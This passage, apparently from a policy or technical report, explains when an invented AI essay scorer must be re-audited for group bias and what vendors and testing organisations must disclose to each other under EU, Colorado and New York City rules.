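Duolingo's account of its writing scorer, by Burstein and colleagues, names the groups and describes how experts approve a new model, but leaves out the results and the limits. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model passed easily or barely, or whether Duolingo has ever rejected one.

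Testing organisations have good reasons to keep essays, questions and prompts secret, but publishing a table of group results alongside the limits would give little help to cheats or competitors. New York City already requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a summary of the audit. Testing organisations could do the same voluntarily and include the results for the version that failed.

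## Which changes require new testing and new documentation?

The specimen record describes version 3.3 of the invented essay scorer. The results in the record come from a language model that the supplier released on 4 May and from essays that candidates wrote in June. If the supplier replaces that model in September, the results will still be accurate for the scorer that was tested, but they will no longer be evidence about the scorer in use.

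An organisation should renew a part of its record when a fact behind that part is no longer true, even if the software hasn't changed. If the testing organisation moves its human scoring to a company with stricter raters, the machine's scores stay the same, but the organisation has to recalculate the SMDs because they now compare the machine with a different standard. If the vendor moves the scorer to a faster server and every benchmark essay gets the same score as before, a dated note is enough.

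The rule is easier to apply if the record lists what each entry depends on, because staff can then see which entries a change affects and leave the rest alone. For example, group A's SMD depends on the model, the prompt, the formula, the essay questions, the raters and the mix of candidates. The share of group A that passes depends on all of these and on the universities' minimum score.

The 2014 *Standards* similarly state that a developer who substantially changes a test should revise or supplement its documentation to keep users' information current. The developer should also tell users how comparable scores from the old and new versions are. Anyone who wants to use scores in a way that nobody has validated is responsible for justifying that use with evidence. The *Standards* give no numerical threshold for a substantial change, so each organisation has to set its own.

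### Five kinds of trigger

A trigger is an event or change that obliges an organisation to test or document again. It may be a change to the system, a change in how people use it, a finding of bias, a remedy or the passage of time.

Changes to the system include a new model, prompt, scoring guide or cut score (the score that separates a pass from a fail). Testing a new scoring guide is especially expensive because the existing human scores follow the old one, and people have to rescore the test essays before the analysis can begin.

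*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) also counts changes to safeguards and human oversight. Suppose the testing organisation saves money by having people score one essay in 50 instead of one in ten. For a language with 800 candidates, the number of human-scored essays falls from 80 to 16, and the standard error of the SMD rises from 0.08 to 0.18. The AI scorer is the same, but monitoring could now easily miss a bias as large as the one the organisation just repaired.

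The use of a test can change even when its software does not. A test may reach a new population or serve a new purpose, as when an employer starts using a university admission test to choose staff. Use can also change without anyone deciding that it should. Schnurr describes staff who gradually begin to use a general-purpose AI assistant for high-risk work. In testing, human raters might start asking a chatbot for a second opinion on difficult essays. The organisation would then be comparing its automated scorer with raters who had consulted a chatbot. The SMDs might look better for that reason alone, and the reason would not appear in any change log.

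A finding is evidence that the record was wrong or has become wrong. A monitored statistic may cross its control limit, one group's appeals may succeed unusually often, or a single complaint may expose a fault, as a teacher's did in Massachusetts. The organisation should mark the affected entry as doubtful as soon as it confirms the finding, because universities may rely on the old entry while the fault is being repaired.

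A remedy also changes the system, so the system needs a new test on every group, though staff may be tempted to stop once the remedy is in place.

A fixed review date limits how long unannounced model updates and similar changes can go unnoticed. New York City requires yearly audits of some hiring tools. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics tells state agencies to test high-risk systems every year, after every model update or significant incident, and when the use or the affected population changes. It also tells them to update the model card every quarter and whenever they retrain the model, detect bias, carry out a remedy or change the intended use. This list is a good start, but a testing organisation should add reworded prompts and new cut scores, which it doesn't mention.

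### Which tests does the EU AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on when a change requires a new assessment. It became law in 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. Its strictest requirements for AI systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk. A list in the Act, Annex III, sets out the uses that normally count, and several of them involve tests:

- deciding who gets access or admission to education or vocational training
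- evaluating what people have learned
- assessing the level of education that a person should receive
- detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests
- evaluating candidates for jobs, or workers for promotion.

The hypothetical essay scorer is very probably high-risk, since universities use its scores to decide whom to admit. The Act has no heading for professional licences, so a licensing exam would have to fit under another heading, such as the evaluation of vocational training. The biometrics heading excludes software whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so it usually does not cover an ordinary face check at login, even though such a check can lock genuine candidates out of a test.

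Question generators are harder to classify. The e-Assessment Association, the membership body for digital testing, points out in *EU AI Act* that drafting content may raise different questions from making or supporting decisions about candidates. Schnurr considers university teachers who use a general-purpose assistant to write exam exercises and sample solutions, then mark students' answers by hand. It is unclear whether this counts as a high-risk use.

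The European Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in the AI Act. The draft gives practical, non-exhaustive examples of systems that should and shouldn't count as high-risk.

A provider can argue that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the relevant article. The provider must document its reasons before launch, register the system and give the reasons to national authorities on request. Providers cannot make this argument for a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling broadly, as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, so the vendor of an essay scorer would have difficulty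 arguing that its system is not high-risk.

### The dates now in force

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including education and employment, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the delay gives businesses more time but does not materially reduce their work.

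Systems already in use on that date get a further exemption. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model of system, so a vendor that lawfully supplied one customer before the date can keep supplying the same design to others. Systems intended for public authorities, probably including those that state examination boards use, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

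Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then change as little as possible. This will be difficult for vendors that rent a language model, because suppliers withdraw old versions. According to an explanatory passage in the original Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", the term that governs changes to systems already under the Act.

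### Technical documentation and substantial modification

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. For education and employment systems, the provider does this assessment itself.

The provider must also write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Its minimum contents are similar to those of a good audit record and include the system's purpose and version, its design and data, dated and signed test reports, its accuracy for particular groups and any potentially discriminatory effects. The documentation must also cover relevant changes the provider makes over the system's life, so a change can belong in the file even if it doesn't require a new assessment.

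Under the July 2026 amendments, smaller companies may use a simplified documentation form. The documentation must also contain a plan for monitoring the system while it is in use. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on that plan, three months before the high-risk rules apply to education and employment.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. As Schnurr explains the definition, a change made after launch is substantial if

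the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, **and**

it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements **or** changes the purpose that the provider assessed.

An organisation that makes such a modification to someone else's system becomes the system's provider. If the testing organisation rewrote the vendor's prompt and changed the scores significantly, it could become legally responsible for the whole scorer. The vendor would normally still have to share information with the testing organisation.

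Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Together these changes are likely to be substantial. It is less clear whether the change is substantial if the retailer only extends the ranking to all its vacancies, lowers the shortlist cut-off or retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. Even routine retraining could shift the results for some demographic groups.

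Under the Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules, which Schnurr cites, a manufacturer doing a new conformity assessment need not repeat tests or produce new documents for aspects that a modification doesn't affect. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

It is less clear how the definition applies to improvements. A repair that reduces bias affects fairness, but for the better. The *Blue Guide*'s criterion is whether the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased, which suggests that a pure improvement would not be substantial. However, a repair can help one group and harm another. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr recommends that the guidelines include examples of changes that are substantial and changes that are not, with numerical thresholds where feasible. Colorado's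 duty to give notice of material updates raises the same question of how large a change must be.

### Planning changes in advance

A provider can avoid repeated conformity assessments by describing future changes in the original one. Under an explicit rule in the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after launch are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and put them in the technical documentation. The invented scorer doesn't learn from candidates, but the general definition of a substantial change also excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned.

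An advance change plan should state which changes it covers, how the provider will test them, which results are acceptable and what happens after a failure. A plan for the invented scorer could look like this:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Changes covered | New releases of the same language model; new prompt wording that leaves the scoring guide and sample essays unchanged |
| Changes not covered | Another supplier's model, a new scoring guide, a new population or purpose, fewer human-scored essays |
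| Test before release | Run the new version on the 10,000 audit essays from June and on a fresh sample that the vendor hasn't seen |
| Limits | The same as in the original audit, including a whole 95% interval within ±0.10 for each group's SMD |
| After a failure | Keep the old version or use human scoring, and begin a full audit |
| Record | Results for every group, the date and the name of the person who approved the change |
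| Expiry | Two years after the original audit |

Suppose the supplier releases a new model in September, and group C's SMD on the June essays moves from −0.04 to −0.06. With 800 essays, the 95% interval runs from −0.11 to −0.01. The new version fails, although −0.06 alone is well inside the limit. The organisation can collect more essays from group C to find out whether the problem is real, but under the plan, the vendor can't release the new version in the meantime.

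Such plans are open to abuse because the provider decides how broad to make them, which Schnurr describes as a strategic choice. A provider could write that its plan covers "all model updates that maintain quality", which would turn almost any later change into a planned one. A better plan lets an outsider tell from the text whether it covers a particular change and whether that change passed.

The vendor might also write the plan, run the test and judge the result itself, so the testing organisation should keep the fresh sample and run the part of the test that uses it. It should also check that the vendor hasn't split one large change into several small ones to stay within the plan.

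A vendor can't assess a model that doesn't exist yet. It can commit in advance to a test and a limit, but an authority might decide that this doesn't count as foreseeing the change. Past updates are a poor guide to future ones, since successive versions in Sunkavalli's study moved scores in opposite directions.

A change can also pass its own test but cause problems in another component. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses that rating to set its alarm thresholds. A planned update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may become less reliable because their developer validated them with the old ratings.

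Testing programmes have similar chains. Suppose the invented organisation investigates anyone whose essay score is at least 1.2 points above their speaking score. If the difference between the two scores averages zero among honest candidates, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the rule flags 2.3% of them. A new model could move every group's SMD from −0.04 to 0.04 and still pass, but essay scores would rise by about 0.06 points and the rule would flag 2.9% of honest candidates. The plan should therefore include a check of every component that uses the essay score.

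Repeated testing also requires essays labelled by group, which can be hard to keep. Under strict conditions, the amended Act lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. One condition is that they delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A vendor that corrects a bias against candidates with a disability might have to delete the labels it needs to test the next version. Essays from volunteers who explicitly agree to longer storage would probably be a safer benchmark.

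### Six changes to the invented scorer

The table applies the general principle and the EU test to version 3.3, assuming that the Act applies and that the vendor has no advance change plan. With a plan, a new model would still need the testing, but if it passed, it might not need another conformity assessment.

| Change | What no longer holds | Substantial under EU law? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
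| The supplier replaces the language model | All the results, because they came from the old model | Probably | Audit and document afresh |
| The vendor rewords the prompt | Perhaps the scores | Only if it affects compliance | Re-test in part, using benchmark essays |
| The vendor adds a new bias penalty | Potentially every group's scores | Unclear, but likely if another group does worse | Audit and document afresh |
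| A university raises its minimum score | Pass rates and impact ratios | Probably not | Re-test in part, without rescoring essays |
| Candidates from a new country join | The claim that the audit covers the test's population | Unclear | Re-test in part, using the new candidates' essays |
| The vendor installs a routine security patch | Nothing, if benchmark scores are unchanged | No | Note it |

**A new language model** needs a full audit because newer versions shifted scores in all of Sunkavalli's comparisons. This audit takes less work than the first one because the June essays already have human scores, but it takes time, and a supplier may give little notice of a change. Lorié and Dadey recommend running operational scoring systems in secure, locally controlled environments. A vendor with its own copy of a model can finish the audit before switching to a new one.

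**Rewording a prompt** can mean correcting a spelling mistake or adding an instruction to ignore minor grammatical errors. Staff can't reliably judge the effect by reading the new prompt. The vendor should run both prompts on the same essays with the same model, so that the prompt is the only difference. By the earlier calculation, 260 essays per group should normally be enough to detect a shift of 0.10 standard deviations. If any group shows a shift close to that size, the organisation should treat the new prompt like a new model.

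**A new bias penalty** is meant to change scores, so testing only the group it should help would miss the main risk, which is to other groups. The first repair left group C closer to the limit, and another change in the same direction could push it past that limit. The documentation should include the reason for the repair and the results for both the old and new versions.

**A higher minimum score** doesn't change anyone's essay score, so the SMDs still hold, but it can have a large effect on pass rates. Under version 3.3, 53% of group A and 64% of group B reach the minimum score that universities most often require, an impact ratio of 0.83. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, raising the minimum by 0.4 points would reduce the pass rates to 34% and 44% and the impact ratio to 0.76, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The organisation should recalculate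 these figures and check how accurate the scorer is near the new minimum.

**A new country** can bring in candidates whose writing the scorer has rarely marked. The existing language groups don't need retesting, because the scorer marks each essay separately. The organisation should have people score the new candidates' essays until it has the roughly 770 it needs for a precise SMD. This applies even if the new candidates share a first language with an existing group, since they may have learned English differently.

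It is unclear whether this change would be substantial under the EU AI Act, because the purpose is still university admission. Schnurr notes that the Act doesn't settle how far a provider can expand a system within one listed use before the change becomes substantial. If the new candidates were school pupils rather than adults, the test would fall outside the use described in the record, and the organisation should audit it again.

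**A security patch** needs only a dated note if the benchmark scores before and after it differ no more than they normally do between runs. The organisation should confirm this, because suppliers sometimes combine security fixes with other changes. A patch to proctoring software needs an extra check, since tighter security could stop a screen reader from working.

### Do broad triggers discourage repairs?

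If every repair leads to a long and expensive assessment, a vendor may prefer to leave a known bias unfixed. Schnurr warns that a very broad reading of "substantial modification" would discourage providers from improving their systems, and recommends generally excluding routine changes. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes Schnurr's paper, and technology companies would benefit from a narrow reading. But Schnurr's concern is reasonable, especially for a small vendor.

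The exemption for older systems makes the problem worse. A vendor whose biased scorer was in use before December 2027 may not have to comply with the high-risk rules. But if the vendor repairs the bias and the repair counts as a significant design change, it has to comply with all of them. The vendor could save money by leaving the bias in place, at least until a customer or a discrimination claim forces it to act.

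Narrow triggers carry a different risk, because small changes can add up unnoticed. Suppose the vendor rewords its prompt eight times in two years, and each change lowers group A's SMD by 0.02, taking it from −0.03 to −0.19. If the vendor compares each version only with the one before and ignores shifts below 0.05, it never investigates. Comparing each version with the last fully audited one would show a shift of 0.06 at the third change, which is above the threshold.

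Changes in random directions only partly cancel out. If each change typically moves the SMD by 0.02 up or down, the typical total shift after nine changes is 0.02 × √9 = 0.06. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to the compliance burden.

The objection is much stronger against repeating the whole legal assessment than against keeping a log and running benchmark essays. A sensible policy would be to record every change, compare each new version with the last audited one, and require a full audit when the total shift reaches a limit or the review date arrives. To get repairs to candidates sooner, the vendor could release a repair once it has passed on every group with enough essays, then finish the less urgent documentation within a month.

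The AI Office could state in its guidelines that a tested repair is not a substantial modification if it reduces a documented bias and keeps every other group within the original limits. This would remove much of the incentive to leave bias uncorrected. The same rule should apply to older systems. Small groups such as group D would stay on the list of open risks until the organisation had enough of their essays for testing.

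## What must developers and deploying organisations tell each other?

A testing organisation can't audit a new language model if it doesn't know the model has changed. In the invented case, the language model company released a new version on 4 May, group A's scores fell, and the testing organisation issued faulty results for May and June.

The vendor may have been careful and still missed the bias. Suppose it scored a fixed set of benchmark essays every day, with the same mix of first languages as the real test. On 4 May, group A's benchmark scores dropped by 0.15 standard deviations and the other scores stayed the same. Group A writes 8% of the essays, so the overall average fell by 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.012 standard deviations, or about 0.01 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The vendor doesn't know which essays come from group A, so it could see only this small change in the average and found nothing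 to report.

The testing organisation knows each writer's first language but not the release date, so it can't tell why group A's standardised mean difference (SMD) fell. If the vendor sends its daily benchmark scores by essay number and the testing organisation adds the first languages, they can see that only group A's scores changed and that they changed on 4 May.

### What should each side send?

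The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection and AI, has proposed a division of labour for hiring tools. Gray and Rice (2026), in *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies*, recognise four parties: the foundation model provider, the developer, the deployer and the end user, such as a recruiter. They give most of the work to the developer and the deployer. The developer can best test the system and state what it is for, while the deployer can best judge whether it suits a particular use. Developers often have no access to a deployer's data, so they tend to test on public, aggregated or synthetic data.

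Under these practices, the developer tells the deployer about:

- the intended purposes and any prohibited uses
- known limitations, including groups for which nobody has validated the tool
- how it trained and tested the tool, and how well the tool performed
- what it did to reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination
- whether it uses the deployer's data for training
- how to configure and supervise the tool.

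The developer reports serious incidents and new risks discovered after launch. It may give the deployer "test access", so an employer can try the tool on its own hiring data before relying on it. The deployer monitors the tool and tells candidates how it is used, including any departure from the developer's instructions.

Staff from Workday, LinkedIn, UKG and Dayforce, which all sell software or services to employers, contributed to the practices. The list of disclosures doesn't explicitly include results for each group, and the duty to test for bias applies only as far as is "reasonably feasible". Gray and Rice also don't list what the deployer should send back, although they recommend feedback channels and reasonable cooperation.

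The tables below fill these gaps for the invented essay scorer. The timings are suggestions, and few of them come from any law.

| From the vendor to the testing organisation | When | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model, prompt and settings | With every score | A version code in the data file |
| Intended uses, excluded uses and untested groups | Before the contract and after any change | A model card |
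| Results for each group, with formulas, numbers of essays and intervals | Before the contract and with each new version | A table, with the scores behind it on request |
| A planned change | At least 30 days before | A notice, with benchmark scores from both versions |
| An unplanned change, a fault or a bias that another customer found | Within one working day | A message to a named person |
| The date when the supplier will withdraw the current model | As soon as the vendor knows | A notice |

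| From the testing organisation to the vendor | When | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the test and what the scores decide | Before the contract and before any change | A short description |
| How it combines machine and human scores | Before use and before any change | A written rule |
| Each group's SMD, with its interval and number of essays | After each test window | A table without personal data |
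| Essays and human scores for testing a new version | Before each release | Files with code numbers instead of names |
| Changes to the raters or the scoring guide | Before they take effect | A notice |
| A confirmed bias, or a pattern in appeals | Within one working day | A message, followed by the evidence |

The vendor should notify the testing organisation before it changes the scorer. With 10,000 candidates in a month, the scorer marks about 330 essays a day, 27 of them from group A. If the notice arrives ten days after the change, the new version has already scored about 3,300 essays. Including a version code with every score would at least reveal the change on the first day, even if the vendor forgot to send a notice.

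### From one group's scores to the model company

Once the testing organisation has confirmed the bias against group A, it sends the vendor the SMD and its formula, the dates, and the code numbers of the affected essays. The vendor replies with its change log and daily benchmark scores. The log shows the model release of 4 May and no change to the prompt, so the new model is the likely cause.

The vendor then has to find out which features of the writing affect the new model's scores. Suppose group A's first language has no articles, and its speakers often leave out "a" and "the". The vendor writes 200 short texts, removes five articles from a copy of each, and scores both versions with the old and new models. If the missing articles lower the score by 0.1 points under the old model and 0.3 under the new one, the vendor has a plausible explanation. Human raters should score the same texts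 for comparison.

The vendor can send this test to the language model company without sharing any candidate's essay. The vendor includes the settings and both sets of scores, and asks how long the old version will remain available and whether the company knows of related changes. The company is unlikely to retrain a general-purpose model for one essay scorer. It may keep the old version running for a few more months or add the texts to its own tests, but the vendor will probably have to repair the scorer itself.

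The vendor also has to warn its other customers. If three more testing organisations use the same version, speakers of group A's language are probably losing points on those tests too. An organisation with only 50 human-scored essays from the group might take years to notice the problem by itself.

### What Colorado's new law requires

Colorado has made part of this exchange a legal duty. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a law on automated decisions that replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers tools whose output, which can be a score, is more than a trivial factor in certain decisions about a person and affects the result. Those decisions include admission to education and employment.

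The law applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), which matters because many testing organisations are non-profits. However, it excludes fraud prevention, including identity verification, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary face check and might not cover a cheating detector. Professional licences aren't on the list of covered subjects, unless they count as essential government services.

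From 1 January, a developer must give each deployer:

- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used for training, as far as the developer knows them
- known limitations and risks, and the circumstances in which nobody should use the tool
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- the information that the deployer needs for its own notices to the people affected.

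The deployer must tell people in advance that it uses the tool. If someone then gets an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. It must also tell them how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, but only if the developer has supplied this information. People can ask for human review where this is commercially reasonable, and for the correction of inaccurate personal data, but not of scores.

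In a hiring test, the vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer. The roles are less clear in the invented admission test. The university makes the decision, so it could be the deployer even though it never uses the scorer directly. The testing organisation could then be a developer, because it supplies the score. The law doesn't mention independent testing organisations, so one that operates in Colorado should prepare for both roles.

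### Notices, records and missing tests

A Colorado developer must also notify deployers "within a reasonable time" about two kinds of change. A material update is a new version, patch or setting that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the tool's outputs, performance or intended use. Replacing the language model would normally be a material update. An intentional and substantial modification is a deliberate change that materially alters the tool's intended, advertised or contracted use, such as adapting the scorer for school pupils. The developer must also report changes to the tool's limitations and risk controls.

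In the invented case, the vendor would have a weak argument if it claimed that a shift of 0.012 standard deviations gave it no reason to expect a material effect, because newer models shifted average scores in all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons. But the law doesn't require notice before a change, so the testing organisation needs to put the 30 days' notice in its contract. The developer may publish the details as release notes if it also tells each deployer directly that they are available.

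Developers must keep records for at least three years after creating them, and deployers must keep theirs for at least three years after the decision. Suppose a developer documents a version in January 2027, and a candidate submits a score from that version to a university, which rejects the application in December 2028. The developer may delete its record in January 2030, but the university must keep records about the decision until December 2031. A deployer should therefore save its own copy of everything the developer sends.

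The law's main weakness is that it requires developers to disclose known limitations but not to look for them, so a vendor that has never compared groups has no known difference to report. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) lists risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care among the requirements of the 2024 Act that legislators dropped. Critics had called the earlier law too complex and burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

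Information also flows only from developer to deployer. A deployer that discovers a bias has no legal duty to tell the developer, so the developer's other customers may never hear of it.

The company that supplies the language model may have no duty to disclose anything. In Colorado, a company that makes a component counts as a developer if it intends or markets that component for a covered tool, but not if someone builds it into one without the company's actual knowledge. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), draft rules the state's attorney general published in August, would require a "midstream developer" that builds a covered tool into its own product to make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on. One of the examples is a company that builds an application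 on another firm's language model. But if the language model company doesn't count as a developer, it doesn't have to write that documentation, so the midstream developer may have nothing to pass on.

### Colorado's rules are still in dispute

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules before 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office published a first draft on 11 August and a revised draft on 6 October, then held a hearing on 26 October.

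The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. The request is reasonable because the final rules may appear just weeks before they apply.

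Crenshaw also objected to rules that would require deployers to name the sources of personal data and would presume that they know their vendors' sources. Naming the sources could be hard for an employer whose tool draws on data brokers. It would be much easier for an organisation that runs an essay test, because most of the personal data come from the candidate.

Civil-society groups think the rules are too weak. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

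Enforcement may start after the duties take effect. The AI company xAI sued in April to block the 2024 Act. Davis Wright Tremaine explain that the court barred the attorney general from acting on violations of that Act or its replacement that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended.

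When enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case under the new law. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be corrected, the organisation will usually get 60 days to correct it before facing a case. The attorney general doesn't have to offer this period for knowing or repeated violations.

### The EU requires reports in both directions

The EU's AI Act goes further than Colorado's law. Its high-risk rules, which will apply to education and employment from December 2027, require the provider to supply instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The vendor of the invented scorer would probably need to include results by first language, since these are clearly relevant to an English test.

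| | Colorado | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer test the system? | No | Yes, against measures and thresholds set in advance |
| How does the deploying organisation learn of changes? | Notice within a reasonable time | Instructions that cover planned changes and software updates |
| What must the deploying organisation report back? | Nothing | Relevant monitoring data, risks and serious incidents |
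| How long must they keep records? | Three years for both | Ten years for the provider's technical documentation, six months for the deployer's logs |

A deployer in the EU must monitor the system as the instructions describe. If it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the authorities. The provider must normally report the incident within 15 days of learning of it.

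Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a scorer could be one. An SMD of −0.15 doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, but a testing organisation that waited for a court ruling before telling its vendor would miss the purpose of the rule, and more candidates would get faulty scores in the meantime.

Since August 2025, the EU has required suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation about the models' abilities and limits. This includes details such as a model's release date and acceptable uses, but a vendor shouldn't expect it to include a test of whether essay scoring differs by first language. The provider of a high-risk system must also have written agreements with its component suppliers about the information and technical help they will provide.

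A deployer can take on all the provider's duties, including testing and documentation, by substantially modifying a system, putting its own name or trademark on one that is already on the market, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the invented testing organisation dropped its vendor and scored essays with a general-purpose chatbot, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's supplier would normally have to cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

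### Can a vendor be liable for discrimination?

The main US case on this question is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday itself in 2023, although the employers made the hiring decisions.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley's main claims against Workday go ahead. The judge reasoned that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer hands it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software took part in decisions and didn't merely apply the employers' criteria. The judge rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to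 join the age discrimination claim.

Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies. But they show that a vendor can't count on getting such a case dismissed just because its customer is the employer. Both came from a trial court and concerned hiring, so they don't bind other courts or settle who is liable for a university admission test.

Under a new Colorado law, both a developer and a deployer can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and courts must divide the fault between them. If a court found the developer 60% at fault and the deployer 40%, the developer would normally pay 60% of the damages. A contract can't shift the developer's share to the deployer, because the law voids clauses that protect either side from the results of its own discrimination, though both may still buy insurance.

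A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to. This gives developers a financial reason to write down exactly what a scorer is for, but it may also tempt them to exclude so many uses that the exclusions mean little. A testing organisation should refuse a document in which the developer advertises a scorer for admission tests but excludes "high-stakes decisions".

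### When a vendor says the information is secret

A vendor can keep its prompt secret and still share version codes, release dates and group results.

The testing organisation can check that a prompt is unchanged without reading it. The vendor runs the prompt through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and sends that code with each batch of scores. Changing even one letter of the prompt changes the code, so a new code means a new prompt. Nobody can practically work out a long prompt from its code. A dishonest vendor could keep sending the old code, so the benchmark essays are still necessary.

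Colorado's August draft would let a developer withhold only trade secrets and information that other laws protect, and would require it to state its legal grounds. The developer would still have to provide enough information to meet its duties, in a form that doesn't reveal the secret. Gray and Rice similarly advise organisations to give a more general answer rather than no answer.

### How can they share results without sharing private data?

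The vendor doesn't need to know candidates' first languages to test a new version. The testing organisation can remove names from the essays, give each essay a code number and send them to the vendor. The vendor returns each essay's scores from the old and new versions. The testing organisation then adds the first languages and human scores on its own computers, calculates the SMDs and sends back only the group results.

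Those results show the vendor that a bias exists but not why. To help find the cause, the testing organisation can send the vendor two sets of essays with the same mix of human scores, one written by group A and one by everyone else, labelled "set 1" and "set 2". The essays still wouldn't be completely anonymous, because an expert might recognise the writers' first language from their errors, and some candidates write about their own lives. Staff should remove identifying details, and the contract should forbid the vendor from using the essays for anything else or keeping them after the test.

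### Audits under legal privilege

In the US, communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice are generally privileged, so an opponent in court can't demand them. National Law Review's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence Systems for Bias in Employment Decision-Making* (2025), by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, advises employers to have lawyers direct every significant audit. The employer can later prepare a non-privileged summary for regulators as a separate project.

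Legal privilege may encourage an organisation to investigate a suspected bias honestly, as Gray and Rice also argue. But it also discourages sharing, because an organisation that shows a privileged report to its vendor may lose the protection. If it withholds the report, the vendor can't fix the problem and the vendor's other customers don't find out. Law firms also have an interest in recommending privileged audits, because they earn fees from directing them.

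Separating measurement from legal advice works better. The testing organisation calculates its SMDs after every window as ordinary quality control, without involving lawyers, and shares them with the vendor under the contract. If a result looks serious, lawyers can assess the legal risk in a privileged memo that stays within the organisation. Sending the SMDs to a lawyer doesn't make them privileged. An opponent might obtain them, but the organisation would also have evidence that it looked for bias and acted on what it found.

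### What if the other side refuses?

A small testing organisation may have little influence over a large vendor, and the vendor may have even less over a language model company with millions of customers. The contract is the best place to start, because a vendor that wants the sale has a reason to accept terms it could refuse afterwards. Ogletree Deakins recommend that employers secure audit rights, access to data, documentation and a duty to fix problems. Several small organisations could adopt the same clauses, perhaps based on Rupp's examples for US states, so that a vendor can't easily claim that no other customer has asked for them.

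Some safeguards need no cooperation beyond normal service. The testing organisation can mix its benchmark essays with real ones, so that the vendor scores them without knowing which they are. This will reveal a change of model even if nobody announces it. The vendor can guard against unannounced changes by its own supplier if it uses a model with downloadable parameters.

If the vendor still refuses to share group results, the testing organisation can calculate them from its own human-scored essays. It can also insist on the right to end the contract and recover its data. The threat to leave is credible only if the organisation has another scorer ready or enough human raters to take over.

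## Do audits required by law find and correct bias?

A testing organisation that can't get audit results from its vendor might hope that a law will make them available. In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI tools, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers hiring and promotion, so it doesn't apply to the invented admission test, but it can apply to an employer that uses an AI-scored test to choose staff.

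### What Local Law 144 requires

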